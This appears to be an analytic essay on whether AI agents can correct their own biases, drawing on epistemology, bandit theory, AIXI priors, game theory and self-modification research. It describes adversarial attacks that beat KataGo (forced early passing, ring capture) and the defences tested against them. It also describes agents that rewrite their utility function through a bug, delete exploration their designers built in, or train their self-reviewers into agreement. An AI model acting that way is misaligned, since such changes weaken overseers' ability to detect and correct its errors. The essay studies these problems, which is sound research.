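In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) ask what an agent should do when it learns that its own faculties are defective. They distinguish learning that a faculty is unreliable, meaning it tracks the truth poorly, from learning that it is anti-reliable, meaning it tends to give wrong answers. An agent should ignore a compass whose needle swings at random, but it can use one that always points south to find north once it knows about the fault.

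*Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen 2007) recounts Egan and Elga's example of a geologist called Professor X, who studies the record of a Professor Z and concludes that Z's beliefs about geology are highly inaccurate. She then finds out that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga advise her to change her opinions until they are no longer so inaccurate, because her past errors are evidence that her present views are wrong too.

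On this account, an agent can't keep its opinions and also regard them as badly mistaken. Under the Brier score, a coherent agent that is certain of its own probabilities expects a score of p(1 − p) on a question to which it assigns probability p, and this is never more than 0.25. Anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to everything. The agent therefore can't expect to do worse than someone who knows nothing about the subject, though it may do much worse.

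The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves Professor X without a reason to revise. If she thinks only her past self was mistaken, her present opinions need no correction, and if she thinks her present self is mistaken, she is incoherent.

Christensen's solution is to drop the assumption that a rational agent is certain of its own probabilities. He imagines planning a walk in London while suspecting that he is too optimistic about the weather. He thinks that if his confidence in sunshine is 80%, the real chance is only 60%, and he is 90% sure that his confidence is 80%. These beliefs commit him to a confidence in sunshine between 54% and 64%. The lower limit is 0.9 × 0.6, and the remaining 10% of probability can add at most 0.1. If his confidence is actually 80%, he is incoherent, but he can fix this by lowering it.

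The same reasoning would correct A. If A believed that it wins only half of the fights it gives itself a 70% chance of winning, and was fairly sure that it was giving this one 70%, it would have to lower its estimate to about 50% to be coherent. But Professor X learned the direction and rough size of her error from a record of her mistakes. A first needs to learn the same about its own error, and it can't do that from the estimate itself.

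Knowing about a bias may not be enough to correct it either. In *On overrating oneself... and knowing it* (2005), Elga observes that most people overrate their own abilities and prospects, and fail to correct for this even when they learn about it. In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (2010), Bommarito disputes the claim that it is never rational to believe oneself an anti-expert, and describes cases in which real people become more rational by believing it. The limits that Egan and Elga proved may therefore have little bearing on agents that are far from ideal.

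An agent without a record of its mistakes could instead examine where its beliefs came from. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) argues that rational agents must be able to defend the origin of their priors. Suppose you inherited a gene for optimism and your sister did not. Genes are inherited at random, so you would have been no more likely to get this one in a world where optimism was justified. It seems irrational to be more optimistic than your sister just because you inherited the gene.

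To make this precise, Hanson imagines a version of the agent that does not yet know which prior it will receive. The probabilities of this earlier agent are its pre-prior, q. He calls the agent pre-rational if, for every event E,

q(E | the priors that all the agents received) = p(E),

where p is the agent's own prior. In other words, if the earlier agent learned which priors everyone had received, it should end up with exactly the probabilities that the later agent has. It follows that the agent must believe its prior would have been different only in situations where the chances of the events were different too.

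Hanson applies the condition to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each attributes the disagreement to their different priors. To keep his view, each must believe that the process that formed his prior was sensitive to the size of the universe, and that the other's prior was sensitive to that size only to the extent that the two priors varied together. Nothing in genetics or upbringing supports such a belief. If the astronomers agree closely enough about how their priors arose, they must have the same prior.

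Suppose A and B both learn that their developers trained them in contests where confident agents tended to win. Different training would have made each less confident without changing the odds in this dispute. If A accepts this, it can't still treat its 70% as a guide to the odds, and neither can B. The demand can therefore expose a bias that no comparison among A's current beliefs would reveal.

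This check works only if the agent knows enough about its origins and judges them fairly. Hanson allows different agents to have different pre-priors, so A's pre-prior could overrate A as much as its prior does. If A believes that training selected agents for good judgement of their own chances, it can keep its 70% estimate and still be pre-rational. A and B could also agree on a wrong figure.

Not everyone accepts the demand, either. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls Hanson's argument worth careful thought but not clearly right. Philosophers also disagree about the simpler question of whether you should trust a belief less after learning that something irrelevant helped cause it. Schechter notes that the answer may seem clearly yes, but that Elga has defended a very different view.

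The more dependable remedy is a track record, established by an external check, of how often the agent was right at each level of confidence. If only 70% of the claims it was 90% sure of were true, it knows to lower its confidence in similar claims to roughly 70%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an agent can coherently believe it is miscalibrated, provided it is at least slightly unsure of its own probabilities or reliability.

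A small external check can reveal errors that an agent would miss however often it reviewed its own work. After its many reviews, the planner still has about 100 errors among its 1,000 conclusions. Suppose someone who does not share its habit picks 50 of the conclusions at random and compares each with what happened on site. On average they will find 5 errors, and the chance of finding none is under 1%. The planner would then know that its reviews had missed something, though it might still have to work out what.

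This needs observable outcomes and a sample that resembles the cases the agent cares about. Calibration differs with skill and circumstances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so a good record on schools may be weak evidence of accuracy on hospitals. The agent must also accept the check's results. If the planner can exclude any overrun it considers bad luck, it is back in the doctor's position. The agent may have no track record for some of its most important beliefs, such as its odds in a war it has never fought.

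### What to do when a check raises the alarm

Even when a check works, the agent has to decide how to respond to the result. A pilot might calculate that she has enough fuel to reach an airport 50 miles beyond her planned destination, then see that she is flying at 10,500 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair her judgement without her noticing. Her altitude is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether her reasoning was sound, whereas a leaking tank would be evidence about the fuel itself.

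Philosophers disagree about whether she should still believe her result if her calculation was correct. Christensen thinks a warning like this can take away her justification, even if the warning is misleading. She can't dismiss it by pointing to her calculation, because the calculation is what is in doubt.

Michael Titelbaum reaches the opposite conclusion. He holds that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires, so if the pilot's reasoning was sound, she should give up her doubt about it.

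Maria Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that the pilot doesn't have to give up either attitude. The instruments can justify her belief that she has enough fuel while the altimeter justifies her belief that her reasoning is suspect. Believing something while judging that the belief is unjustified is called epistemic akrasia, and many philosophers consider it irrational. Sophie Horowitz, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, points to its odd consequences. If the pilot stays confident about the fuel, she may have to conclude that she has been lucky. If it turned out that she kept her belief only because she was short of oxygen, she would have to be glad of the shortage.

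Titelbaum's view gives little guidance to an agent trying to correct itself. Suppose Anton and Ana reason from the same evidence to opposite conclusions, and only Anton reasons well. Both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60% of the time. A rule of keeping whichever conclusion the evidence actually supports would suit Anton, but Ana can't apply it because she thinks the evidence supports hers. An agent whose self-evaluation shares its bias is in Ana's position.

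Lasonen-Aarnio gives a more practical argument for heeding warnings of error. Most credible warnings are accurate, so an agent that habitually ignores them will do worse than one that heeds them. Heeding only the accurate ones would be better still, but she thinks that such habits "are not normally humanly feasible". To do this, a person would have to be sensitive to an error they had failed to detect.

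The philosopher Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that some AI agents could get worse if they withdrew every conclusion that their self-evaluation rejected, even though the case for such a veto looks good. A person can usually draw on her sense that something has gone wrong when she assesses her own reasoning. In an artificial agent, however, the process that decides which conclusions to keep might use information that the self-evaluation cannot access.

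In his example, an outside evaluator has warned against each of an agent's 1,000 conclusions. The warning is accurate for 900 of them and misleading for the other 100, where the agent's reasoning was sound. The agent scores 1 for keeping a sound conclusion, −1 for keeping an unsound one, and 0 for dropping either. It therefore scores 0 if it drops everything and −800 if it keeps everything. With only these options, it should defer to the warnings.

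Now suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and 45 of the 900 unsound ones. The agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, so it scores 95 − 45 = 50. Its self-evaluation has no access to the signal but has other evidence, such as the result of an imperfect test of the disputed step. The self-evaluation approves a conclusion when the test is favourable and rejects it otherwise.

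| What the agent does | Verdict of the self-evaluation | Sound conclusions | Unsound conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Keeps | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Drops | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Drops | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-evaluation is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, approving 40 sound conclusions and rejecting 880 unsound ones. But a veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-evaluation rejects, and the self-evaluation is wrong in 57 of those. With the veto, the agent would keep only the 39 conclusions in the top row, and its score would fall from 50 to 37.

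A judge that is right 92% of the time can do harm here because most of its correct verdicts make no difference. Of its 920 correct verdicts, 836 reject unsound conclusions that the agent was going to drop anyway. The disputed cases are unusual because the agent's signal is present in all of them, and that signal mostly accompanies sound reasoning. An agent deciding whether to follow its self-evaluation should therefore check how often the self-evaluation is right when the two disagree, since its overall accuracy could be misleading.

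In the example, the signal is 19 times as likely to accompany sound reasoning as unsound reasoning. Agolli calculates that, with these proportions and scores, this ratio must be above 9 for the agent to do better by following the signal than by dropping every conclusion. If the signal appeared in 135 of the 900 unsound cases, the ratio would be about 6. The agent would then score −40 by following the signal and would do better to drop every conclusion.

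The example shows that such an agent is possible, but nobody has shown that any current system fits it. Agolli cites experiments in which classifiers reading a language model's internal states detected its wrong answers better than the model did when judging its own answers. In other experiments, a model's internal confidence predicted whether it would change its answer when challenged. But these studies measured whether answers were correct, and an agent can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. To fit the example, a system would need a signal that tracks sound reasoning, keeps guiding the system after a credible warning, and stays hidden from its self-evaluation.

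Sometimes the self-evaluation is right and the conclusion it checks is wrong. Agolli describes an auditing agent that decides a firm has paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries have the same identifier, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. Its self-evaluation rightly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. A veto would help here, but this conflict looks just like the earlier one, so the agent can't tell from the disagreement alone which side to correct.

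He proposes that a rejection should normally lead to further checking, and that a self-evaluation should veto conclusions only where there is evidence that doing so improves results. Suppose the agent reports its conclusions to others, again gaining 1 point for each sound report and losing 1 for each unsound one, and can give up 0.2 points to find out for certain whether a conclusion is sound. If it reports all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked, it scores 57 − 44 = 13. If it checks them first and reports only the sound ones, it scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. The 39 conclusions that the self-evaluation approves are so reliable that checking them would lose more points than it saves. So the self-evaluation is useful for deciding what to check, even though it would do harm as a veto.

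A developer might instead try to remove such conflicts by rewarding the agent whenever its conclusions and its self-evaluation agree. The agent could earn that reward by reasoning better or by learning to approve whatever it already believes. In the planner's case, an independent review caught 180 of the 200 errors only because it could disagree. If training made the reviewer always agree with the planner, all 200 errors would pass, and the planner's records would show a perfect score.

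## Will experience correct what self-examination misses?

An agent can reduce a bias it hasn't identified if it keeps seeing the errors that bias causes. The building planner may never notice that it blames the weather too often, but it will see that a school it expected to finish in June opened in August. If it compares enough forecasts with actual finishing dates and adjusts its estimates accordingly, the bias will shrink even if the planner never understands where it came from.

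An agent can learn from its record that it is overconfident, even with no insight into its own reasoning. Suppose agent A has a long series of small disputes with B. A is 95% sure that its long-run win rate is 70% and assigns the other 5% to a rate of 50%. It then wins 10 of the first 20. That result is 5.7 times as likely if the true rate is 50%, so Bayes' rule raises A's probability for the lower rate from 5% to 23%. If A has won 50 after 100 disputes, that probability is above 99%.

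Experience corrects biases when outcomes are frequent, arrive soon after the prediction, and do not depend on what the agent chooses to do. Weather forecasting meets all three conditions, and so does much training with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers. Wars are too rare to test beliefs this way. The argument that experience will correct biases relies on theorems showing that Bayesian agents converge on the truth, but these theorems also require a prior that does not exclude the truth.

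An agent's control over outcomes is the biggest obstacle to correcting its biases through experience. Its beliefs determine what it does, and its actions determine much of the evidence it gets.

### Options the agent never tries

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. Suppose the planner buys concrete monthly from a supplier whose service is worth 6 a month to it. A new supplier would be worth either 10 a month or nothing, and one order would reveal which. The new supplier is in fact worth 10, but the planner thinks this is only 10% likely. It expects an order to be worth 1, so if it considers only the current month, it will stay with the old supplier.

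Every month it receives the 6 that it predicted. Its forecasts about its own orders are perfect, and it loses 4 a month.

A planner that looks further ahead has a reason to experiment. A trial order costs it 5 on average, but there is a 10% chance, by its own estimate, of gaining 4 in every later month. If n months remain after the trial, the order is worth placing when

0.1 × 4 × n > 5,

which means at least 13 months. If the planner's probability were 1% instead of 10%, it would need 148 months. Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't help, because the trial isn't free.

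Even with an endless future, a trial may not be worthwhile, because most agents value a payoff less the later it comes. If each month's payoff counts for 90% as much as the one before, gaining 4 in every later month is worth 36 in total. A 10% chance of that is worth 3.6, less than the 5 that the trial costs, so the planner is right, given its beliefs, never to place the order. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) shows the same problem for a seller who can choose among a few prices and doesn't know how customers will respond. Even if the seller follows the best possible policy, it may never learn the truth about demand.

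An agent can also get stuck through bad luck, even if it starts without any bias. Say that one supplier delivers 80% of orders on time and another delivers 60%. The planner tries each twice, and from then on uses whichever has the better average so far. There is about a 3% chance that the better supplier is late both times while the other is on time at least once. The planner then never goes back to the better supplier, because its average stays at zero while the other's stays above zero.

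If the worse supplier had been lucky instead, the planner would have kept using it and seen its average settle near 60%. Experience corrects an agent's overestimates of the options it uses, but not its underestimates of the options it avoids. Random errors can therefore turn into a bias, because the ones that remain are mostly too pessimistic.

Building a successor doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *How to incentivize self-interested agents to explore when they prefer to exploit?* (2024) describes a sequence of agents that each choose once and pass their results on to the next. If the first agent picks the option that looked better beforehand and gets a good enough payoff, no later agent will try the other option. But *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) points out that such sequences can still find the best option in some kinds of problems. For instance, if payoffs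 are fixed and each agent makes two choices but counts only the better payoff, the first agent will try both options because the second choice can't lower its payoff.

### A prior that predicts disaster

Perfect reasoning doesn't protect an agent either. AIXI is a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of ideal intelligence. It gives some prior probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, updates by Bayes' rule, and takes the actions with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could run it. Because its prior includes every computable environment, AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own actions accurately, but this result doesn't cover actions it never takes.

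Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how a prior can keep AIXI from ever taking them. They start with any policy that a program could carry out, however poor. They then define a trap world, which behaves exactly as an ordinary AIXI would expect for as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent departs from the policy even once, the trap world gives it zero reward forever. The new prior is a mixture:

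½ × trap world + (ε/2) × ordinary prior,

where ε is a small positive number. The two weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. Relative to each other, the trap world has a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary prior ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.1, these are about 91% and 9%.

While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can shift weight from one to the other. After a million steps, it still gives the trap world 91%. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so the most it can expect from a departure is

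0.91 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.09.

If it expects the policy to bring 0.2, it will follow the policy, even if another course of action would really bring 0.9.

Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. Random guessing would get half of them right, but this kind of prior, which they call dogmatic, can hold the agent to a policy that gets only a third right. An agent that cared only about its next reward would abandon that policy, because the threat of endless punishment would not affect it. AIXI keeps to the policy because it also cares about later rewards, though the same patience could lead the planner to leave its old supplier.

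Leike and Hutter agree that such a prior is unnatural. That doesn't rule out someone building an agent with one, because nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which priors are natural. Requiring a prior to have a short description doesn't settle this, because the length depends on the programming language used, and someone has to choose that too. Their result does have an important exception. An agent will learn to act as well as possible if it is far-sighted enough and considers only worlds in which it can always get from any situation to any other.

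So an agent can get stuck like this only if it believes some mistakes are permanent. That belief is often reasonable, which makes milder versions of the trap easier to imagine. For example, an agent might think that if it lowered its defences once, it would not survive to learn whether it had needed them.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

A false belief about how other agents would react can survive in the same way. Fudenberg and Levine (1993) named this situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. They can still be wrong about how the others would respond to moves that nobody makes.

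Suppose A and B have the same quarrel every year, and A can either hold firm or make a concession. Holding firm is worth 4 to A. If A concedes, it gets 0 if B attacks and 7 if B concedes in return. A believes that concessions invite attack and puts the chance of an attack at 80%, so it expects 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 from conceding and holds firm. B would have returned the concession, but A never finds out because it never concedes. After twenty years without an attack, A may even think that its firmness has kept the peace, though there would also have been no attacks if B had never intended any.

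The opposite error would be easier to discover. If A wrongly believed that concessions were safe, it would make one, B would attack, and A would discover its mistake if it survived. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, illustrate this with a ruler who takes one unit of a peasant's harvest in peacetime and all four units in wartime. A statistician notices that high taxes bring in four units and low taxes only one, and recommends high taxes every year. The peasant then has no reason to plant, and revenue falls to zero. The ruler can see that the policy has failed and drop it. But if a false belief stops the ruler from trying a good policy, the ruler never sees evidence of the mistake.

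Experiments on people suggest that these errors are expensive. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Responders often knowingly give up money by refusing ungenerous offers. Proposers lose money without knowing it, because they never find out which other offers the responders would have accepted. Fudenberg and Levine report that the proposers' losses were three to five times as large as the responders'. People in these experiments typically play only about ten rounds, so they have little to gain from testing other offers. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that a business would keep a bad price for the same reason, since it gets a lot of feedback on its pricing.

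More patient players experiment more, and in the long run they will test enough to correct their beliefs about the immediate response to a move. But false beliefs about what would happen two or more steps away can last no matter how patient the players are. If A tried a concession, it would learn how B reacts. It might still be wrong about what B would do if A later took the concession back, because that situation would come up too rarely to be worth testing.

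A could also correct its belief without an experiment, by thinking about what B wants. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a version of self-confirming equilibrium in which players use information about one another's payoffs to predict responses to moves that nobody has made. If A knows that B gains more by returning a concession than by attacking, A can infer that B won't attack. But A needs to know B's payoffs, and an agent that overestimates its opponent's hostility may be wrong about them too.

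### Why rewriting code does not supply evidence

In these cases A and the planner lack observations, and no change to their own code will produce any. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) makes a general argument of this kind. It lists four ways a Bayesian agent could get better at prediction: calculating Bayes' rule more accurately, calculating it faster, starting from a better prior, or getting better data. An agent that rewrites its own code can improve accuracy only until the calculation is exact, and speed only up to the hardware's maximum.

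Benthall concludes that the agent has no intelligent way to improve its prior from within, because a prior does not come from data. Better data can always help, but the agent has to get it by interacting with the world.

Benthall's claim about priors is too strong if Hanson is right that an agent can have reason to revise a prior after learning how it acquired that prior. But facts about the prior's origins are also data, and rewriting code does not supply them. Benthall's argument is weaker support for his larger conclusion, that an AI could not rapidly make itself superintelligent, because he leaves open how hard it would be to collect more data, and an agent might already have plenty that it could use better. He accepts that his case is not decisive.

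He also warns that adding data from a biased sample can make predictions worse. An agent that learns from its own choices always has this problem to some degree. For example, the planner's records are full of deliveries from the supplier it already preferred.

### What self-play missed in Go

Some agents can generate practically unlimited experience. A program for the board game Go, for example, can play against itself millions of times, with exact rules and a clear result in every game. If experience reliably removes blind spots, it should remove a Go program's.

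In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began to attack it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches through possible continuations before each move. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and training adjusts its estimates to match the results of those games. It therefore learns to judge who is winning from the same games that teach it which moves to play.

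In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go AI KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network about any position, but had no access to the network's weights. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers added a rule to stop early passing, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

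A new adversary, trained the same way against the patched version, found a different weakness. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. This error is an epistemic bias because KataGo repeatedly overestimates its chances in these positions.

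The patch made little difference to the new attack. The table shows the results against KataGo without the patch. "Visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% |
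| 10,000,000 | 72% |

Although the last two figures rest on only 50 games each, more search clearly helps. It still leaves most of the problem in place because every step of the search uses the same network. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary is a weak Go player that human amateurs can beat. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games, then used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never trained against. People had practiced against KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

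### Attempts to repair the weakness

Once people knew about the ring attack, they could train Go programs against it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training a new adversary against each. In the games below, the defended program used 65,536 visits per move.

| Defence | Games the new adversary won |
|---|---|
| Practice on positions taken from the attack | 56% |
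| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

KataGo's developer introduced the practice positions in December 2022, and the figure in the table is for a version from May 2024. After the practice, the original adversary stopped winning. But the researchers trained that adversary further, and it found a slightly different ring that KataGo still misjudged. Another adversary found an unrelated way to make KataGo give away two stones needlessly. That adversary won 91% of its games against a version from December 2023 at 512 visits, though it did less well against deeper search.

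For the second defence, the researchers trained a defender against the latest adversary, trained an adversary against the new defender, and repeated this nine times. With a modest amount of search, each defender usually beat the adversaries it had already faced. The researchers then trained a fresh adversary, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final defender. It won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did provide some protection.

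The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might have made large rings hard to recognise. But a program that used a vision transformer instead had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining explanation is self-play. A program that only plays against an equally strong opponent that chooses moves in the same way may have little incentive to explore, and can settle on a rule for judging groups of stones that fails on rings. They haven't shown this directly, and they allow that the cause could lie in deep learning more generally.

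Experience corrected the particular failures it exposed. The researchers found it fairly easy to defend against any fixed attack. But the correction didn't extend to close variants, which look much alike to a human player and are equally easy for one to counter.

KataGo is an imperfect test of the argument because it did not choose its own training and had no goal of finding its flaws. An agent that could change itself after every defeat would be harder to beat repeatedly. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that adapt during an attack as a possible next step. Still, the people who trained KataGo's defences knew what the weakness was and could measure it at any time. A self-improving agent would often have much less information about its own biases.

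### Exploration, simulation and varied opponents

The direct remedy for untested beliefs is to test them on purpose. One method is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. A planner that gives the new supplier a 10% chance of being good would place a trial order in about one month out of ten until it learned whether the supplier was good. It would almost certainly find the better supplier within 50 months. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names Thompson sampling as a way to ease AIXI's problem with bad priors.

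For the planner, a failed trial wastes one month's concrete. If a trial could be fatal, the method is much less attractive. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that explores enough that its average shortfall from the best possible result shrinks to zero in any computable world. To do this, it has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The guarantee also measures the shortfall only against the best the agent could do from its present position. An agent in an inescapable trap meets it easily, because no action available there would do any better.

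The small tests a cautious agent might run first can mislead it. In another example from Fudenberg and Levine, two countries grant monopolies to a foreign investor. When one occasionally refuses to grant a monopoly, the investor moves all its money to the other, so refusal seems to leave a country with nothing. If both refused, the investor would stay in both, and each country's investment would produce more total benefit than under monopoly. The data from the occasional refusals are accurate, but they don't show what would happen if both countries changed policy. Similarly, A could concede something trivial and learn little about how B would treat a serious offer.

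Simulation avoids the danger of real trials, but the agent has to build the simulation from what it already believes. If A simulates B as an opponent that attacks after 80% of concessions, a million runs will give A a precise estimate of 80%, whatever the real rate is. KataGo could simulate the rules of Go perfectly, but in ordinary self-play its search predicts the opponent's moves with its own network. The adversary's search predicted KataGo's moves with KataGo's network, so it could find moves that worked against KataGo in particular.

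This suggests training against opponents that play differently. Both groups of Go researchers recommend methods that maintain a population of strategies, which they consider promising but unproven for Go. These methods could require a lot of computing power. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Adding more opponents may not add much variety either, since every adversary in those nine rounds attacked a ring. To encourage variety, Tseng and colleagues started two other adversaries from an earlier stage of training, before the ring attack had developed. One found the trick with the two stones, and the other attacked a ring again.

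The adversaries were so useful because an opponent that profits from a flaw has a reason to look for it. No opponent profits from A's mistake about concessions, because B loses by it too. B could correct the mistake by conceding first, but if B believes the same thing about A, it will also hold firm.

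## Can self-modification make an error permanent?

An agent can usually notice a bad decision afterwards. If the building planner orders too little concrete, it sees the shortfall a week later and judges it by the same standards it used when it placed the order. But if the planner approves a change to its own reasoning, it then uses the changed reasoning to judge everything that follows, including any proposal to undo the change.

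Suppose the planner reviews 100 finished jobs. Eighty ran late, and it blames the weather for 70 of those delays. It decides that bad weather is distorting its records, so it rewrites its review procedure to ignore any job whose delay it blames on the weather. That leaves 30 jobs, 20 of which finished on time. An engineer then proposes that it add a quarter to all its time estimates. On the full record, this would improve 80 estimates and make 20 worse. On the new record, it would improve 10 and make 20 worse, so the planner rejects the change.

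The planner could restore the full record if it had kept a copy, but it has no reason to by its current standards. This is entrenchment, in which the agent uses an error to judge or make later changes, making the error harder to correct.

An agent might try to avoid making an error permanent by never changing the part of itself that judges changes. Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that any modification needs something outside it that stays fixed. Once a system can also edit its evaluators, he writes, "the criterion by which replacement is judged may itself become replaceable." But freezing the evaluator also makes any bias in it permanent.

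### A simple model of a biased judge

The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers in a real system. An agent overrates its chances by some number of percentage points. In each round of self-modification it removes a share k of this bias. But it chooses the changes with biased judgement, and the bad ones it lets through add back a share s. After n rounds,

remaining bias = starting bias × (1 − k + s)ⁿ.

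| Share removed (k) | Share added back (s) | Bias at the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 10 | 16 | 26 |

The agent is equally good at removing bias in all three rows. The outcome depends on whether it removes more than it adds, and it has trouble seeing what it adds because it approved each of those changes as an improvement. If it counted only what it removed, it would expect to have 0.3 points of bias left after ten rounds, but in the last row it would have 26.

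An error can also last without growing. Suppose the bad changes add 0.6 points each round, however large the bias is. With k at 0.3, the bias falls towards 2 points and stays there, because at that level the agent removes 0.6 points a round and adds 0.6 back.

### What perfect rationality guarantees

The formal result most favourable to self-modification comes from Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, an agent chooses at every step both an action in the world and the policy it will follow next. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. In a second version, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. They ask whether letting the agent make any such change at any time does harm.

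Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type in a new utility function, one that gives the highest possible score whatever happens. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time. It uses the bug, and then has no reason to win at chess.
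- An "ignorant" agent doesn't take into account that changing itself will change what it does later. It is indifferent between modifying itself and not, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent foresees the effects of the change and scores them by its present utility function. It leaves the bug alone, because its future self would play worse chess.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will do just as well in the situations it reaches, so the option to self-modify is harmless.

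But "just as well" means as judged by the agent's own beliefs and its original utility function. The agent still learns from what it observes, but it can't modify how it forms beliefs, because the model lets it change only its policies and goals. If agent A started out overrating its chances against B, it could satisfy every condition of the theorem and go on overrating them. The theorem rules out changes that the agent would expect to regret, and A doesn't see its overconfidence as a mistake.

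Everitt and colleagues also point out that a realistic agent could make a false belief last. Exploration usually lowers expected utility by the agent's own estimate, so the agent may remove any exploration its designers built in. The impatient planner, for example, estimated that a trial order with the new concrete supplier would cost 5 and bring 3.6. If its designers had made it place such orders at random, it would gain 1.4, by its own estimate, for each trial it avoided. It would therefore delete the procedure, which was its only way of finding out that the new supplier was better.

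### How small imperfections can grow

No real agent will meet these conditions exactly, so it matters what happens to one that nearly does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but weakens the agent in four ways. For each, it calculates the most value the agent could lose.

The agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ, so a payoff one step away counts for γ times as much as the same payoff now. Its discounted total is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In the table, ε is the size of the imperfection and t is the step number. For the impatient agent, γ* is the correct discount factor and k is the number of steps it takes for the agent's own discounting to halve a payoff's value.

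| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | Example, out of a possible 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Its choices fall short of the best available by up to ε | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to 1/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.1: 0.1 at step 1, about 1 at step 23, all 10 from step 45 |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 0.2 |
| Its probabilities for what it will observe next are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.01: about 1.7 |
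| It discounts the future too heavily | about (2(γ*)ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*) | 0.8 instead of 0.9: about 4.4 |

Only the loss from poor choices grows with time, and it grows exponentially because the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose an agent with an ε of 0.1 considers a successor that will behave perfectly for 44 steps and earn nothing from then on. At the first step, the agent values everything after step 44 at less than 0.1 in total, so adopting this successor is within its margin of error. From step 45 on, the agent loses all the reward it could still have earned. An agent with the same margin that couldn't modify itself would never be more than 0.1 short of the best available, whatever situation it was in.

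The other three agents avoid this because they still optimise perfectly. Each is wrong about the world, the goal or the correct discount rate, but never adopts a change that looks worse to it. So if an agent's beliefs are slightly wrong and its choices are otherwise perfect, self-modification won't make the damage grow. This supports the argument for self-correction only in part, because the argument needs the damage to shrink, and it doesn't.

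A fixed bound can also be large. If γ is 0.99, the agent's total discounted utility is at most 100, and the bound on its loss from a 1% error in its beliefs is 99.5. Tětek and colleagues show that for some agents the true worst-case loss is at least half the bound. The loss can be this large because a patient agent plans many steps ahead, and a 1% error at every step adds up.

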